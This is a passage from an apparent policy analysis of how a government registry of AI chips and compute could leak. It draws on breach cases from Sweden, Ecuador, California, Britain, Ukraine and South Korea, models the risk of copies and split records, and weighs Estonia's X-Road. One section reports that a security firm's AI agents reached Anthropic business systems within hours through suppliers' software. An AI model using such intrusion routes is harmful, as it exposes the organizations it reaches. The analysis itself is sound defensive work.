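The number of breaches is also uncertain. Langevin said in 2007 that his subcommittee was examining only the attacks that had become public. Others may never have been detected. BIS noticed its intruders because they locked an official out of an account, Microsoft told Commerce about the stolen email, and outsiders had to warn CISA.

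## Leaks through contractors, misconfiguration and carelessness

A national register can also leak without a break-in. Sweden gave unvetted foreign contractors unrestricted access to an agency's computers. A company in Ecuador left records on nearly the whole population on an open server, California published the names of gun permit applicants, and a British official emailed out a list of Afghans who feared the Taliban. In all but the Swedish case, the records leaked from a copy rather than the original database.

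### Sweden's outsourced registers

The Swedish Transport Agency keeps the national road traffic register and issues driving licenses. In April 2015 it hired IBM's Swedish subsidiary to run its computers, because the agency that had been running them was giving up the work. IBM's staff had to learn the systems over the summer, and Swedish law required them to be vetted before handling secret records.

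Vetting took longer than the timetable allowed, and managers had told the agency's board that each month of delay would cost about 10 million kronor. Between May and September the director-general, Maria Ågren, signed four waivers so the work could go ahead. The official inquiry, *Granskning av Transportstyrelsens upphandling av it-drift* (Bull, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2018), found that the first waiver listed three laws the agency might break and included a warning that the disclosed information could help someone attack the agency.

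Several security staff told the inquiry that they had drafted this waiver to show that nobody could waive such rules, and were surprised when Ågren signed it. Others involved disputed that. Ågren said she had understood the waivers to be permitted, temporary exemptions.

About 30 people at IBM and its subcontractors then received administrator rights without vetting. Some worked for companies in Serbia and the Czech Republic that apparently had not yet signed a security agreement. The agency had no narrower set of rights ready, so these accounts gave access to practically its whole computing environment. Only the mainframe and the production of driving licenses stayed with vetted Swedish staff.

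In June 2015 the agency's security chief warned Ågren in writing that the armed forces and the police might no longer be able to use the protected identities that Swedish law allows them. He also reported the waivers to the Security Police, who opened a formal inspection in September, but IBM still took over on November 1.

Ågren later accepted a criminal penalty for carelessness with secret information. In August 2017 the government commissioned the inquiry and ordered the agency to find out which records unvetted staff had handled and what harm could follow (*Uppdrag att kartlägga hanteringen av vissa uppgifter*, 2017). Parliament's constitution committee questioned the Security Police, Ågren and the agency's former chairman in hearings collected in the Riksdag's *Utfrågningar*.

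Bull and colleagues blamed an unrealistic timetable, poor communication and, most of all, the agency's ignorance of which of its records were sensitive. The agency still did not know in 2017, so its revised contract with IBM treated all data as sensitive and allowed only vetted Swedish staff, at an extra cost of about 190 million kronor over five years. The inquiry thought this arrangement was unsustainable, because vetting everyone is expensive and treating everything as secret can weaken the protection of data that really is secret.

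The law already required vetting before access, which would have stopped the leak, but the agency had no way to enforce this against its own management. When its computer security staff objected to the new accounts in August 2015, the project took them out of the approval process. If an outside body such as the Security Police had been required to confirm the vetting before any account could open, Ågren's signature would have made no difference.

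### Ecuador's population on an open server

*Ecuadorian Breach Reveals Sensitive Personal Data*, published by vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, describes a server in Miami that held 18 gigabytes of records about people in Ecuador and let anyone read them without a password. vpnMentor's researchers found the server in September 2019 while scanning the internet for unprotected databases. It apparently belonged to Novaestrat, an Ecuadorian data analysis company.

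The database had 20.8 million entries, although DW's *Massive data breach hits almost all Ecuadorians* (2019) puts the number of people affected at about 17 million. The rest were duplicates, outdated entries and records of people who had died. A typical entry gave a person's national identity number, home address, relatives, employer and salary. About 7 million entries also included details of accounts at the state social security bank.

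No single agency collects all of this data. Autonomia Digital's *Analysis of the Novaestrat Leak* (2019) traces it to several likely sources, including the civil registry, the tax service and the national transit agency. Somebody had already combined the data, so a thief would not have needed to.

How Novaestrat got the data is less clear. The telecommunications minister, Andrés Michelena, denied that anyone had hacked the government and said the data had been stolen from two or three public institutions, according to Primicias' *Las instituciones públicas del país son vulnerables a la filtración de datos* (2019). El Comercio reported that two former mid-level officials had founded the company and that, according to Michelena, people connected with it had worked on the national information system. Autonomia Digital mentions claims that the agencies sold the data under contract. The National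 Assembly voted unanimously to investigate, according to Primicias' *Asamblea pide la comparecencia de ministros Romo y Michelena por filtración masiva*, but Michelena gave his explanation before any inquiry had reported.

vpnMentor's researchers thought that basic measures such as requiring a login could have prevented the exposure. That is true of the Miami server, but a password there would have protected only one copy. On September 24 the same researchers announced that another organization had the data too. It was selling subscriptions, had updated its copy as recently as August, and had itself suffered a breach in January.

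A limit on bulk exports from the original databases would therefore have helped more than a password. An agency that required approval for every large export and logged each one might have stopped the data from leaving, and would at least have known who took it.

### California's firearms dashboard

On June 27, 2022, the California Department of Justice published an interactive web page of firearms statistics. The department intended to show only totals, but a file behind the charts contained the names of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry a concealed weapon. A law firm hired by the department investigated what had gone wrong and reported its findings in Cohen, Michael and Wong (2022), *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations*.

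The analyst who built the page had extracted more personal data than the charts needed and loaded it into Tableau, a program for making charts. Tableau had separate permission settings for the project, the workbook and the individual sheet. The analyst followed informal notes from former colleagues and blocked access to the underlying file at the workbook level but not at the sheet level, so visitors could download it. The analyst claimed not to know that both blocks were necessary.

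Managers and other staff had reviewed the page for four months, but they looked at the charts and how easy the charts were to use, and nobody checked what was in the file.

On the evening of the launch, a stranger warned the attorney general on Twitter. The analyst wrongly assured a supervisor, with a demonstration, that the public could not reach the file. Meanwhile, visitors' downloads had filled the server's storage and caused it to fail. The technicians fixing it either had not heard about the warning or did not connect it with the failure. They added storage, and the page went back up at 9:30 p.m. with the same file still accessible to the public.

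Most of the downloads happened after that. By the time the department took the page down late the next morning, people had downloaded all or part of the file about 2,734 times from 507 internet addresses.

Cohen and colleagues blamed poor training, a lack of technical expertise, weak procedures and inadequate supervision. Leaving the names out of the file would have been the simplest control, because the wrong setting would then have exposed nobody. The charts did not need the names, and the analyst offered to prepare a version without them that evening. The California Department of Justice announced it would adopt all the investigators' recommendations.

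A government that published regional chip totals could make the same mistake. If an analyst calculated the totals by loading the full list of sites into the charting program, one wrong setting would make the list public.

### The British spreadsheet of Afghan applicants

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Britain resettled Afghans who had worked with its forces. On February 22, 2022, a defense official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside the Ministry of Defence, intending to send only a limited set of records. According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the file had 33,345 lines covering 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives, including data that was "not evident" to the sender.

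The ministry found out 18 months later, on August 14, 2023, when somebody posted the details of ten people from the file on Facebook.

The ministry asked the High Court for an injunction to keep the loss out of the press. On September 1 the court granted a super-injunction, which also bans anyone from revealing that the injunction exists. The court accepted the ministry's argument that the Taliban would very probably obtain the data if the loss became widely known. The order lasted until July 15, 2025, when the government told Parliament and the public about the leak.

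In the meantime the government had set up a secret resettlement scheme for the people it thought were in most danger. The ministry expects 7,355 people to come to Britain as a direct result of the leak, at a cost of about £850 million. The auditors did not receive enough evidence to be confident in that figure, and it doesn't quite fit the ministry's own estimate of £128,000 per person:

7,355 × £128,000 ≈ £941 million

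To comply with the court order, the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately, so it can't say exactly what it has spent.

The danger may also have been smaller than the government feared. Paul Rimmer, who reviewed the policy for the ministry in 2025, concluded that the Taliban were unlikely to target people just because they were on the list. The £850 million is therefore the cost of the government's response rather than a measure of the harm caused by the leak.

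Britain's data protection regulator found that the ministry had suitable policies, but its systems were not designed for sharing records with outsiders, and its staff were rushing because lives were at risk. The Public Accounts Committee, in *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), also criticized the ministry for lacking adequate systems. A shared system that let the outside contact look up individual applicants would have made the attachment unnecessary. An automatic check for hidden or excess data could also have stopped the email.

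The unit that handled the applications had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the regulator. In August 2025 the press reported a cyber incident at a subcontractor that provided ground services at London Stansted Airport. It reportedly involved information on 3,700 Afghans who had traveled to Britain in early 2024. The ministry told the National Audit Office that this was not a breach of its own systems.

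### Where a compute registry's copies would go

Under the 2024 BIS draft rule, companies would have emailed their notices to BIS, so copies would have been in their sent mail before any official opened the notices. Their outside lawyers might also have kept drafts. An official would probably have saved the answers in a shared folder, where an analyst could paste them into a spreadsheet to compare companies.

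Nobody has run a full compute registry yet, so the table is a forecast.

| Copy | Why someone would make it | Closest case | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's spreadsheet | To add up cluster sizes or draw charts | California | Extract only the fields needed, then delete the file |
| Contractor's access or copy | To run or repair the database | Sweden, Stansted | Vetting first, and narrow rights |
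| Test system | To try new software on realistic records | None of these | Invented records |
| Another agency's file | To check shipments or plan for defense needs | Ecuador | Answers to single questions, and a log |
| Allied government's file | To trace chips shipped through its territory | Britain | Only the entries that concern that country |
| Backup | To recover from tampering or deletion | None of these | Encryption, with the key stored elsewhere |

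Programmers like to test new software on real records, because invented ones rarely contain the odd cases that make software fail. But a test system often has weaker logins than the live one, and hardly anyone monitors it.

Copies also accumulate. If five offices each save a new extract every quarter, they will have 40 files after two years. A thief who finds a folder of them can see how the data changed from one quarter to the next.

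The size of the registry affects how it would leak. A registry of fifteen companies' answers would fit in one email attachment, so a single careless message could expose all of it. A registry of individual chips would be too long to open in an ordinary spreadsheet program, so staff would mostly make partial extracts. But it would also have many users, who would make far more extracts than a small registry's users would make copies.

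### How the number of copies changes the risk

Suppose the main database has a chance *m* of leaking in a given year, and each of *n* copies has a chance *c*. If the leaks are independent of one another, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − c)ⁿ

In an invented example, a well-protected main database has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, and each of ten copies has a 3 percent chance. The formula gives a 27.0 percent chance of at least one leak a year. Halving the main database's risk lowers this only to 26.6 percent, while deleting five copies lowers it to 15.0 percent.

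An obvious objection is that most copies contain only part of the registry. If each of the ten holds a tenth of the records, the expected share of the registry exposed each year is

1% from the main database + 10 × 3% × 0.1 = 3% from the copies

The copies would still account for three quarters of the expected loss. Some would matter much more than others, and an extract of the security measures would matter most.

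The result depends on the copies being easier to lose than the original. They may not be, because a foreign intelligence service knows that the main database exists but may never hear of a spreadsheet on an analyst's laptop. If the main database has a 10 percent chance of leaking and each of ten copies has only a 0.5 percent chance, the total risk is 14.4 percent. Halving the risk to the main database cuts the total to 9.6 percent, while deleting half the copies cuts it only to 12.2 percent.

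The cases above cannshow which set of numbers is closer to the truth, because nobody counted the copies that did not leak. I expect the main database to be the bigger risk for a small, closely held register, because of state hackers, and copies to be the bigger risk for a chip registry with hundreds of users.

### Controls on exports and contractors

Analysts can do most of their work inside the registry and take out only the result, such as a total for one region. If they need to export a file, a second official should have to approve it. A cap on exported rows would do little to protect a register of 15 companies, because the whole register would fit under any reasonable cap.

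The holder also needs a list of copies, with an owner, a purpose and a deletion date for each. Without it, the holder can't tell companies what a leak has exposed. The holder could also plant a different invented contact in each copy, with an email address used nowhere else. Any message to that address would suggest that particular copy had leaked. This might catch a fraudster within days, but not a spy who only reads the file.

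Contractors should work on the registry holder's machines where possible, so that they have no copy to lose. The contract should name every subcontractor and country involved, and contractors' accounts should expire when the work ends. An allied government is harder to control, since the United States can't inspect its computers or make it delete a file. BIS might do better to answer an ally's questions one at a time than to send it records.

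All these controls slow people down, so people avoid them. The British official was trying to help people in danger, and the Swedish managers had a deadline. If a customs officer has to wait two days for permission to check a shipment, somebody will eventually email the officer a spreadsheet instead. The approved way of getting an answer has to be at least as quick as sending that email.

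## Whether spreading the records lowers the risk

Staff make stray copies of a database for their work, but a government can also spread a registry's records on purpose. Under partition, each holder has a different part of the records. AI companies might each keep their own and answer officials' questions, or one agency might hold chip sales while another holds training plans. Under replication, each holder, such as an agency or an ally, has a copy of the whole registry. Both arrangements are decentralized, but they affect secrecy very differently.

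### Ten holders against one

Suppose a central register has a 5 percent chance each year of losing all its records to a thief. Now replace it with ten holders that each run the same 5 percent risk, and assume that a breach at one makes a breach at another no more likely. Then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If ten sites each hold a full copy of the registry, a breach at any one of them exposes every record. When each site has an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of losing everything rises from 5 percent with a single site to about 40 percent. If the records are instead divided equally among the sites, each breach exposes only a tenth of them. The expected share lost in a year is then 10 × 5% × 0.1 = 5%, the same as with a single site.

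Partition therefore makes thefts more frequent and smaller. Whether that is an improvement depends on how fast the harm grows with the share lost. A thief with half a registry may learn much less than half of what matters, because some secrets come out only when the thief can join records or see what is missing. A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of the share, so that half the registry does a quarter of the damage. If *p* is each holder's yearly risk, then for ten equal parts

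expected harm = (10p + 90p²) ÷ 100

The first term covers each holder separately, and the second covers pairs of holders that lose their records in the same year. At 5 percent, the result is about 0.007, where 1 means losing everything.

| Design | Chance of any breach | Chance of losing everything | Expected share lost | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One register | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.050 |
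| Ten full copies | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.401 |
| Ten separate parts | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 0.007 |

Splitting the records among ten holders looks about seven times better here than keeping a single register, but the holders may be more careless than one specialist agency. Setting the formula equal to 0.050 gives *p* ≈ 0.19, so the advantage disappears when each holder's risk reaches about 19 percent, nearly four times the central register's. That could happen if ten small security teams split the budget of one good team.

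### What one part is worth

The square is a convenient assumption that fits some adversaries better than others. A government that wants to know which of its smuggled chips the regulator has missed needs the whole registry, so the assumption fits that case. It fits a thief of model weights badly, because the thief may need to know only one developer's security measures and would gain little from a second developer's file.

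If harm grows with the square root of the share of records exposed instead, exposing the first tenth causes almost a third of the total damage. Ten separate parts then have an expected harm of 0.139, nearly three times the single register's 0.050. If harm rises in proportion to the share, the two designs have the same expected harm when each part is as likely to be breached as the single register, and splitting the records is worse if the holders of the parts are any less careful.

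The risk also depends on how the government divides the records. If it divides them by company, a breach exposes everything about one company, including which training run comes next and how the company protects it. If it divides them by field, such as schedules or security measures, a single breach doesn't let a thief match the two. But one holder then has every developer's security measures, and any thief who wants model weights will go there first. For security measures, dividing by company seems clearly better.

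The parts are unlikely to be equal either, because a few companies own most of the largest clusters. If one of ten holders has half the registry's value and the other nine share the rest, the expected harm under the squared rule is 0.016, compared with 0.007 with equal parts. Secret sharing can avoid some of these problems by splitting each record so that no holder can read it from one piece alone.

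### Failures that reach many holders at once

All these figures are valid only if each holder's chance of being breached is independent of the others'. In practice, the holders buy software from the same suppliers, so a thief who finds a flaw in a shared product can use it against every holder that runs it.

In this example, each holder's total risk stays at 5 percent, but part of it comes from a shared event that exposes all ten holders at once.

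| Yearly chance of the shared event | Expected harm from ten separate parts |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.015 |
| 2% | 0.024 |
| 5% | 0.050 |

A 1 percent chance of a shared event that breaches all ten holders at once doubles the expected harm. If the shared event accounts for all the risk, splitting the records among ten holders is no better than keeping them with one. If each holder instead has a full copy, a 1 percent shared risk lowers the chance that at least one copy leaks from 40 percent to about 34 percent, because some of the breaches now happen together. That is still much higher than the risk for a single register.

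MOVEit is a program that governments and companies use to send each other files. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began stealing data through a flaw in it, at least four days before the maker issued a fix. By late June 2024, *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, by the security company Emsisoft, had counted 2,773 victim organizations and almost 96 million people, some of them counted more than once. Villasenor had used the breach of one victim, the state of Maine, as an example of the government's poor record, but the flaw was in a commercial product, and Cl0p also used it against insurers and universities.

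Most of the victims had their data exposed through a third party. An Emsisoft analyst told TechTarget that this was true of 1,690 of the 2,098 organizations counted at the time, or 81 percent. In some cases, according to Emsisoft, an organization used a vendor that used a contractor that used a subcontractor that used MOVEit. Colorado State University did not use the program directly, but six of its vendors exposed its data, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The university had in effect copied its records six times, probably without thinking of it as a security decision.

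A compute registry could easily have the same weakness. Ten developers might keep separate records but send them through one file transfer product, or hire the same law firm to prepare them. Cl0p's attack on MOVEit followed its attacks on three other file transfer products between 2020 and early 2023.

The 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, a cloud storage company, had a different cause. The hackers had stolen customers' passwords, and the affected accounts did not require a second login factor, teiss reported. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake itself. It notified about 165 organizations that hackers might have reached their data, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). Many organizations had independently failed to require a second factor, so one group could steal from them all in the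 same way. A regulator could remove much of this risk by requiring a second factor from every holder.

Neither case exposed every customer's data, so a shared event that exposes all ten holders would be worse than either. But both cases show that the number of holders is a poor guide to how many separate break-ins a thief would need.

### How safely companies keep their records

The simplest way to spread the records is to leave them with AI companies, which already know how many chips they use and what they are training. These companies have more money for security than a government office and have valuable models to protect.

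In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. In a draft report, Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents reached a limited set of business systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

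The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Each has a commercial reason to prefer its own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic depends on customers' trust.

The undisputed part is enough to worry a registry's designer. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's product. Lawyers and compliance staff would probably prepare registry filings in ordinary office software, not on the machines that store model weights, so an attacker could steal a developer's description of its security even if the weights themselves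 were very well guarded.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. OPM, by contrast, took 343 days to notice its second intruder. But even a same-day response might come too late to protect a short filing.

Earlier that year, in April 2026, Anthropic was also investigating a report that outsiders had used its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model through a vendor's systems, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). IAPS reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone with no link to a foreign government. Most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents, IAPS notes. If companies without that duty keep the records, the government may never learn that someone has stolen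 part of the registry.

IAPS also argues that companies probably spend too little on security, since part of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and the country. It adds that foreign hackers also frequently get into high-security government systems, so companies' underspending is not a clear argument for moving the records to an agency.

It is tempting to turn these incidents into a rate. Three incidents among five leading developers over four years would be

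3 ÷ (5 × 4) = 15 percent per company a year

which is uncomfortably close to the 19 percent at which partition stops helping. But the choice of five developers is arbitrary, nobody knows how many incidents stayed secret, and none of the three is known to have exposed anything like a complete registry filing. The calculation shows only that 19 percent is not an absurdly high figure for a company's yearly risk of some kind of breach.

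### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has run its government on partitioned databases since the early 2000s, a decision that followed a leak. In September 1996, national television showed an illegal "superdatabase" that a hacker had compiled, and demonstrated how to look up a home address by name or check the prime minister's debts. The state has tried to avoid central databases ever since, according to *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a guide from the Estonian authority that runs X-Road, known in Estonian as X-tee.

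Each organization keeps its own database and connects it to the others through a security server, a computer that handles all requests from outside. A request works like this:

1. An official's software fills in a fixed form. Nobody can type in a free search, such as one for every black cat on a certain street.
2. The security server signs and encrypts the request, then sends it straight to the other organization's server.
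3. The other server answers only if the two organizations have an agreement that covers the request.
4. Both servers log the exchange. They send the center only a hash, a short fingerprint of the log, which would reveal later changes, as Interoperable Europe explains.

In Veldre's example, a town that finds a lost pet with a microchip looks up the owner in the pet register, then looks up the owner's address in the population register. Similarly, a customs officer could check an AI chip without a table of every chip, buyer and location. The officer would give the manufacturer the serial number to find out who bought the chip, then ask the buyer where it is.

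The design protects the stored records better than it guards against misuse of an authorised login. Veldre mentions that a police officer who issues a speeding ticket triggers a complex request, of a kind that can involve dozens of databases. A thief with that officer's login could use the system to combine records, one person at a time. The fixed forms and the logs would make copying a whole population's records this way slow and conspicuous. They would protect a register of 15 companies much less, because 15 requests in a morning could look like normal use.

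X-Road also has a center, although no data passes through it. The center admits members, issues the certificates that identify them, and distributes the list of who offers which data. The system's documentation calls it a "centrally managed distributed data exchange layer". Supporters' claim that X-Road has no single point of failure is true of a single exchange between two servers, but a thief who could issue false certificates might be able to impersonate any member.

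The most useful independent evidence is the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Administration and reliability of X-Road*, which describes the system as of December 2020. It then had 725 members, of which 525 were private organizations, and handled nearly 133 million requests in a month. The auditors found the center fairly reliable, with one significant interruption in three years that its components had caused. The members had installed only 164 security servers between them:

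725 ÷ 164 ≈ 4.4 members per server

Many members must have shared a security server, and they all depended on the same X-Road software. A flaw in that software could affect organizations whose databases are entirely separate.

The auditors were more critical of how members handled each other's data. Some authorities gave out data without any agreement, and few checked whether recipients followed the agreements they had signed. None of the audited national authorities verified a private company's security before connecting it, relying instead on the company's promise that its security was adequate. The auditors warned that these gaps could let people read or change records without permission. The authority that runs X-Road agreed that it needed a working way to inspect private members, but preferred to put the detailed requirements in contracts rather than regulations.

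X-Road has grown since then. Nortal, a technology company that promotes the system, counts 1,083 connected organizations and about 21 million requests a day, nearly five times the rate in the audit. This is good evidence that partition can work for a whole country, but weaker evidence about secrecy, because a system can answer requests promptly while a thief copies one member's database unnoticed.

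A compute registry would depend even more on private holders than X-Road does. The officials who run Estonia's population register have no reason to lie about who lives where, but a dealer who had smuggled a thousand chips would keep the official records of those chips. The regulator would need a second source, such as the manufacturer's sales records, or a cryptographic hash of the dealer's earlier records, which would show if the dealer had changed them.

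### When the records go offline

Replication protects against loss of access better than partition does, the reverse of their ranking for theft. Ten full copies are hard to disable at once, but if one part of a partitioned registry is lost, no one else has those records.

On December 19, 2024, a cyberattack disrupted the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which runs about 60 state databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Ukraine's security service suspected a hacking group from Russian military intelligence. Without the property register, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*.

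Ukraine's Ministry of Justice first restored the registers that notaries need, then the civil registry, then the Unified State Register, and finally the rest, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025). It finished 32 days after the attack, on January 20.

One ministry ran all of the roughly 60 databases, and a single attack took down the important ones together. The ministry said other state systems kept working. Splitting the records into separate databases apparently did not limit the damage, but having other bodies run the other systems did.

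The justice minister said that Ukrainians' data "have not been lost," according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. This means that the attackers failed to destroy the records permanently, but they may have copied some first.

South Korea lost access to far more systems without an attack when a battery fire hit a government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. The center housed 647 information systems. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and officials expected full restoration to take weeks, according to *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (Lee, 2025). Separating agencies' databases does not prevent this kind of loss if they are all kept in the same place.

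The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the 647 systems, or 4.3 percent, had a standby server that could take over at once, and none of the 96 did. A backup also preserves the records, but restoring service from it is slower because technicians have to install it on a working machine. According to Tom's Hardware, 95 of the 96 systems had a backup. The exception was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files, which lost 858 terabytes.

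The outage also made it harder to keep data secret. The intelligence service raised the national cyber alert level because hackers might exploit the confusion, according to The Independent's *South Korea raises cyber threat alert after datacentre fire cripples government services* (2025). If a registry went down, officials would probably collect urgent records by phone and email until it came back, and those records would be easy to steal.

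A month offline would do the most harm to a chip registry that officers use to clear shipments. Partition makes such checks somewhat fragile, because a single check may need several holders. If three holders each have their systems running 99 percent of the time, a question that needs all three succeeds

0.99³ ≈ 97 percent of the time

so about one check in 33 would fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the chips.

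A government can get most of the benefit of replication without creating more readable copies. It can keep one encrypted backup in another city and store the key in a third place. A thief who steals only the backup cannot read the records, and a fire at either site destroys only one of the two copies.

Replication also helps reveal tampering. A smuggler's accomplice who marks a thousand chips as retired in one copy will create a mismatch with the other nine. But copies also disagree when one holder enters an update before another. Veldre gives this as a reason for Estonia's rule that each fact should be officially recorded in only one place. With ten copies of a busy chip registry, inspectors might have to sort through thousands of harmless mismatches to find the suspicious ones.

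### The case for one small register

The model simply assumes a 5 percent risk for the single register. A register of a few dozen companies could be much safer, because it could be kept on a computer with no network connection. If 36 companies reported every quarter, the office would receive 144 filings a year, or fewer than three a week. Couriers could bring them on encrypted drives, and a handful of officials could read them in a guarded room.

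The intruders who broke into OPM, CSAT, BIS and the Commerce Department's email all came in over a network, and they could not have reached an isolated machine that way. The flaws in MOVEit and the stolen Snowflake passwords would have been useless against it, and AI agents that search the internet for weaknesses could not reach it either. The remaining routes are a disloyal official, an infected drive and a theft from the room where the machine is kept. Guards can watch one room more easily than auditors can inspect ten companies.

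Isolation would make the register harder to use. Officials would have to enter or load every update by hand, and someone would have to walk to the room to answer an urgent question from another agency. Officials would also be tempted to take an extract back to their desks. Veldre quotes a rule from the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson that a large system becomes insecure if it is designed for easy access and impossible to use if it is made watertight. A register of 36 companies is small enough to avoid the worst of this trade-off.

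The main objection is that a central register adds a place to steal the records from without removing any, because companies still hold the details of their chip counts, training plans and security arrangements after reporting them. The useful comparison is therefore between companies alone and companies plus whatever the government builds. The table uses the squared rule and assumes that there are ten equal companies, that each has a 5 percent yearly risk, and that all breaches are independent.

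| Who has the records | Expected harm |
| --- | --- |
| Companies only | 0.007 |
| Companies and an isolated register with a 0.5% risk | 0.012 |
| Companies and ten agencies with a tenth each, at 5% | 0.018 |
| Companies and an ordinary central register at 5% | 0.057 |

An ordinary central register multiplies the expected harm by almost eight. An isolated one adds much less, and its expected harm is lower than that of ten ordinary agencies as long as its yearly risk of breach stays below about 1.1 percent. Nobody has measured that risk, so the 0.5 percent used here is a guess.

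The objection is also weaker for some records than for others. A company knows how it protects its weights, but it may never have written this down in one place until a regulator asked. The reporting duty then creates a new document at the company as well as at the agency, and the company's copy would exist even if the records stayed with companies. Other records exist only because the government made them, such as an investigator's finding that a Malaysian cloud provider is a front. Those can't be left with the company, so some office has to hold them wherever the rest are kept.

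A registry of individual chips would have too many daily users for the isolated design. Dividing its records among manufacturers and large owners looks more promising than keeping them in one big networked database, provided that somebody inspects the holders. Estonia had not managed to inspect its private members by the time of the audit.

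## Collecting less and in coarser detail

Attackers can't steal information from a registry if the government never collected it. Villasenor advises asking companies only for very general information. To do this, a regulator has to decide what it needs to learn from the registry and collect only the data required for that.

### The least data each question needs

| Question | Least data | Fields it can do without |
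| --- | --- | --- |
| Has this chip left its permitted country? | An identifier for the chip, the country, the date and result of the last check, and a contact | Address, cluster size, training plans, security measures |
| Who could carry out a very large training run? | The name of each company that controls a cluster above the threshold | Serial numbers, address, exact size, security measures |
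| Has computing capacity jumped? | Each company's rounded total on two dates | Serial numbers, sites, training plans, security measures |

Answering the first question requires a long list because it concerns individual chips, but each entry needs little information. The second requires the names of the companies that use the clusters, since the name of the company renting out a cluster does not show who could train a model on it. That list would have been short in 2024, when BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. For the third question, company totals are better than site totals because a company can add a few chips at each of many sites.

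None of these answers requires a description of a company's defenses, which is the field a thief would value most. In the 2024 draft, the government asked for one because it also wanted to know whether model weights were safe. An inspector could check this by visiting the developer, then record only the date and whether the developer passed.

### What each tool blocks and breaks

Raising the reporting threshold keeps small sites out of the register. This prevents a thief from using the register to find small clusters that are missing from public maps, but it also makes the register less useful for finding smuggled chips, because a front company with 3,000 chips would not have to report them. Companies can also stay just below the threshold. Two neighboring clusters of 60,000 H100s would each fall under the 2024 threshold of about 100,000, even though a fast enough link between the buildings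 would make them one cluster well above it.

Size bands replace an exact chip count with a range. If the top of each band is twice the bottom, as in 16,000 to 32,000, the true count is within a factor of about 1.4 of a middle value (here about 22,600). Epoch AI's power estimates are usually about that accurate, so a thief would learn little about the size of a well-known site from its band. The regulator would miss growth within a band, such as an increase from 17,000 chips to 31,000. A thief who saw an entry move up from this band would know that the count was close to 32,000 at that moment, so the holder should update the bands once a year rather than whenever a site changes band.

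Recording a region instead of an address hides sites that outsiders have not found, including those not yet under construction. This does little good if the entry also names the building or an owner with only one site of that size. Recording only a region also makes inspections harder, because inspectors need an address.

Delayed reporting works best for training schedules. If developers report a run three months after it ends, an intruder can't use the report to time sabotage or predict when new weights will be ready to steal. But the regulator also learns of the run too late to require safety tests before it starts. The delay would defeat the purpose of a registry meant to prevent dangerous training, though not of one meant to measure national capacity.

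A registry could store descriptions of security measures separately from training schedules, but, as with any division by field, one store would then hold every developer's defenses. It seems safer for each company to keep its own description and let inspectors read it on site, although regulators would then be slower to notice when several developers rely on the same faulty product.

Fixed deletion dates limit how much history a single theft exposes. Fifteen companies that file every quarter produce 300 filings in five years, but a register that deletes filings after 12 months holds only about 60 at a time. Agencies don't always delete records they have stopped using. An intruder reached the chemical plant database six months after the government had stopped collecting data for it. Early deletion would hurt investigators who discover a smuggling ring and need sales records from three years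 earlier, so the holder could delete a training plan when the run ends but keep a chip's sales history for as long as the chip is in use. The same dates have to apply to backups and staff copies.

### Why k-anonymity fails for the largest sites

Privacy researchers often use a test called k-anonymity to judge whether a table is coarse enough. A table passes if each record matches at least *k* − 1 others in every field that an outsider could use to recognize it. If *k* is 5, a thief who knows a site's region and rough size cannot narrow the search to fewer than five records.

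The test works well for small sites. If a region has 40 sites with 2,000 to 4,000 chips each, an entry that gives only the region and size range is identical to 39 others.

Reporting size in bands would not conceal the largest sites, because there are too few of them. If the bands doubled from 1,000 chips upward, Colossus 2 in Memphis would be the only site on Epoch AI's list above 1,024,000 H100 equivalents, so a thief could identify it by size alone. The next four sites would share the band below, but each is in a different state, so a thief could tell them apart if the registry listed the state. To make all five indistinguishable, the registry would have to leave out the state and merge the top bands into "more than 512,000."

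Even then, a thief could learn something if the five entries shared a value in another column. For example, if all of them listed a training run starting in April, the thief would know every site's schedule without knowing which entry was which.

A regulator also can't contact a company if the register identifies it only as one of five or more. The test is therefore more useful for tables that a government publishes or shares than for its own working register. For the largest sites, whose locations are public anyway, the surest protection is to leave out the users, schedules and defenses.

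### One site at three levels of detail

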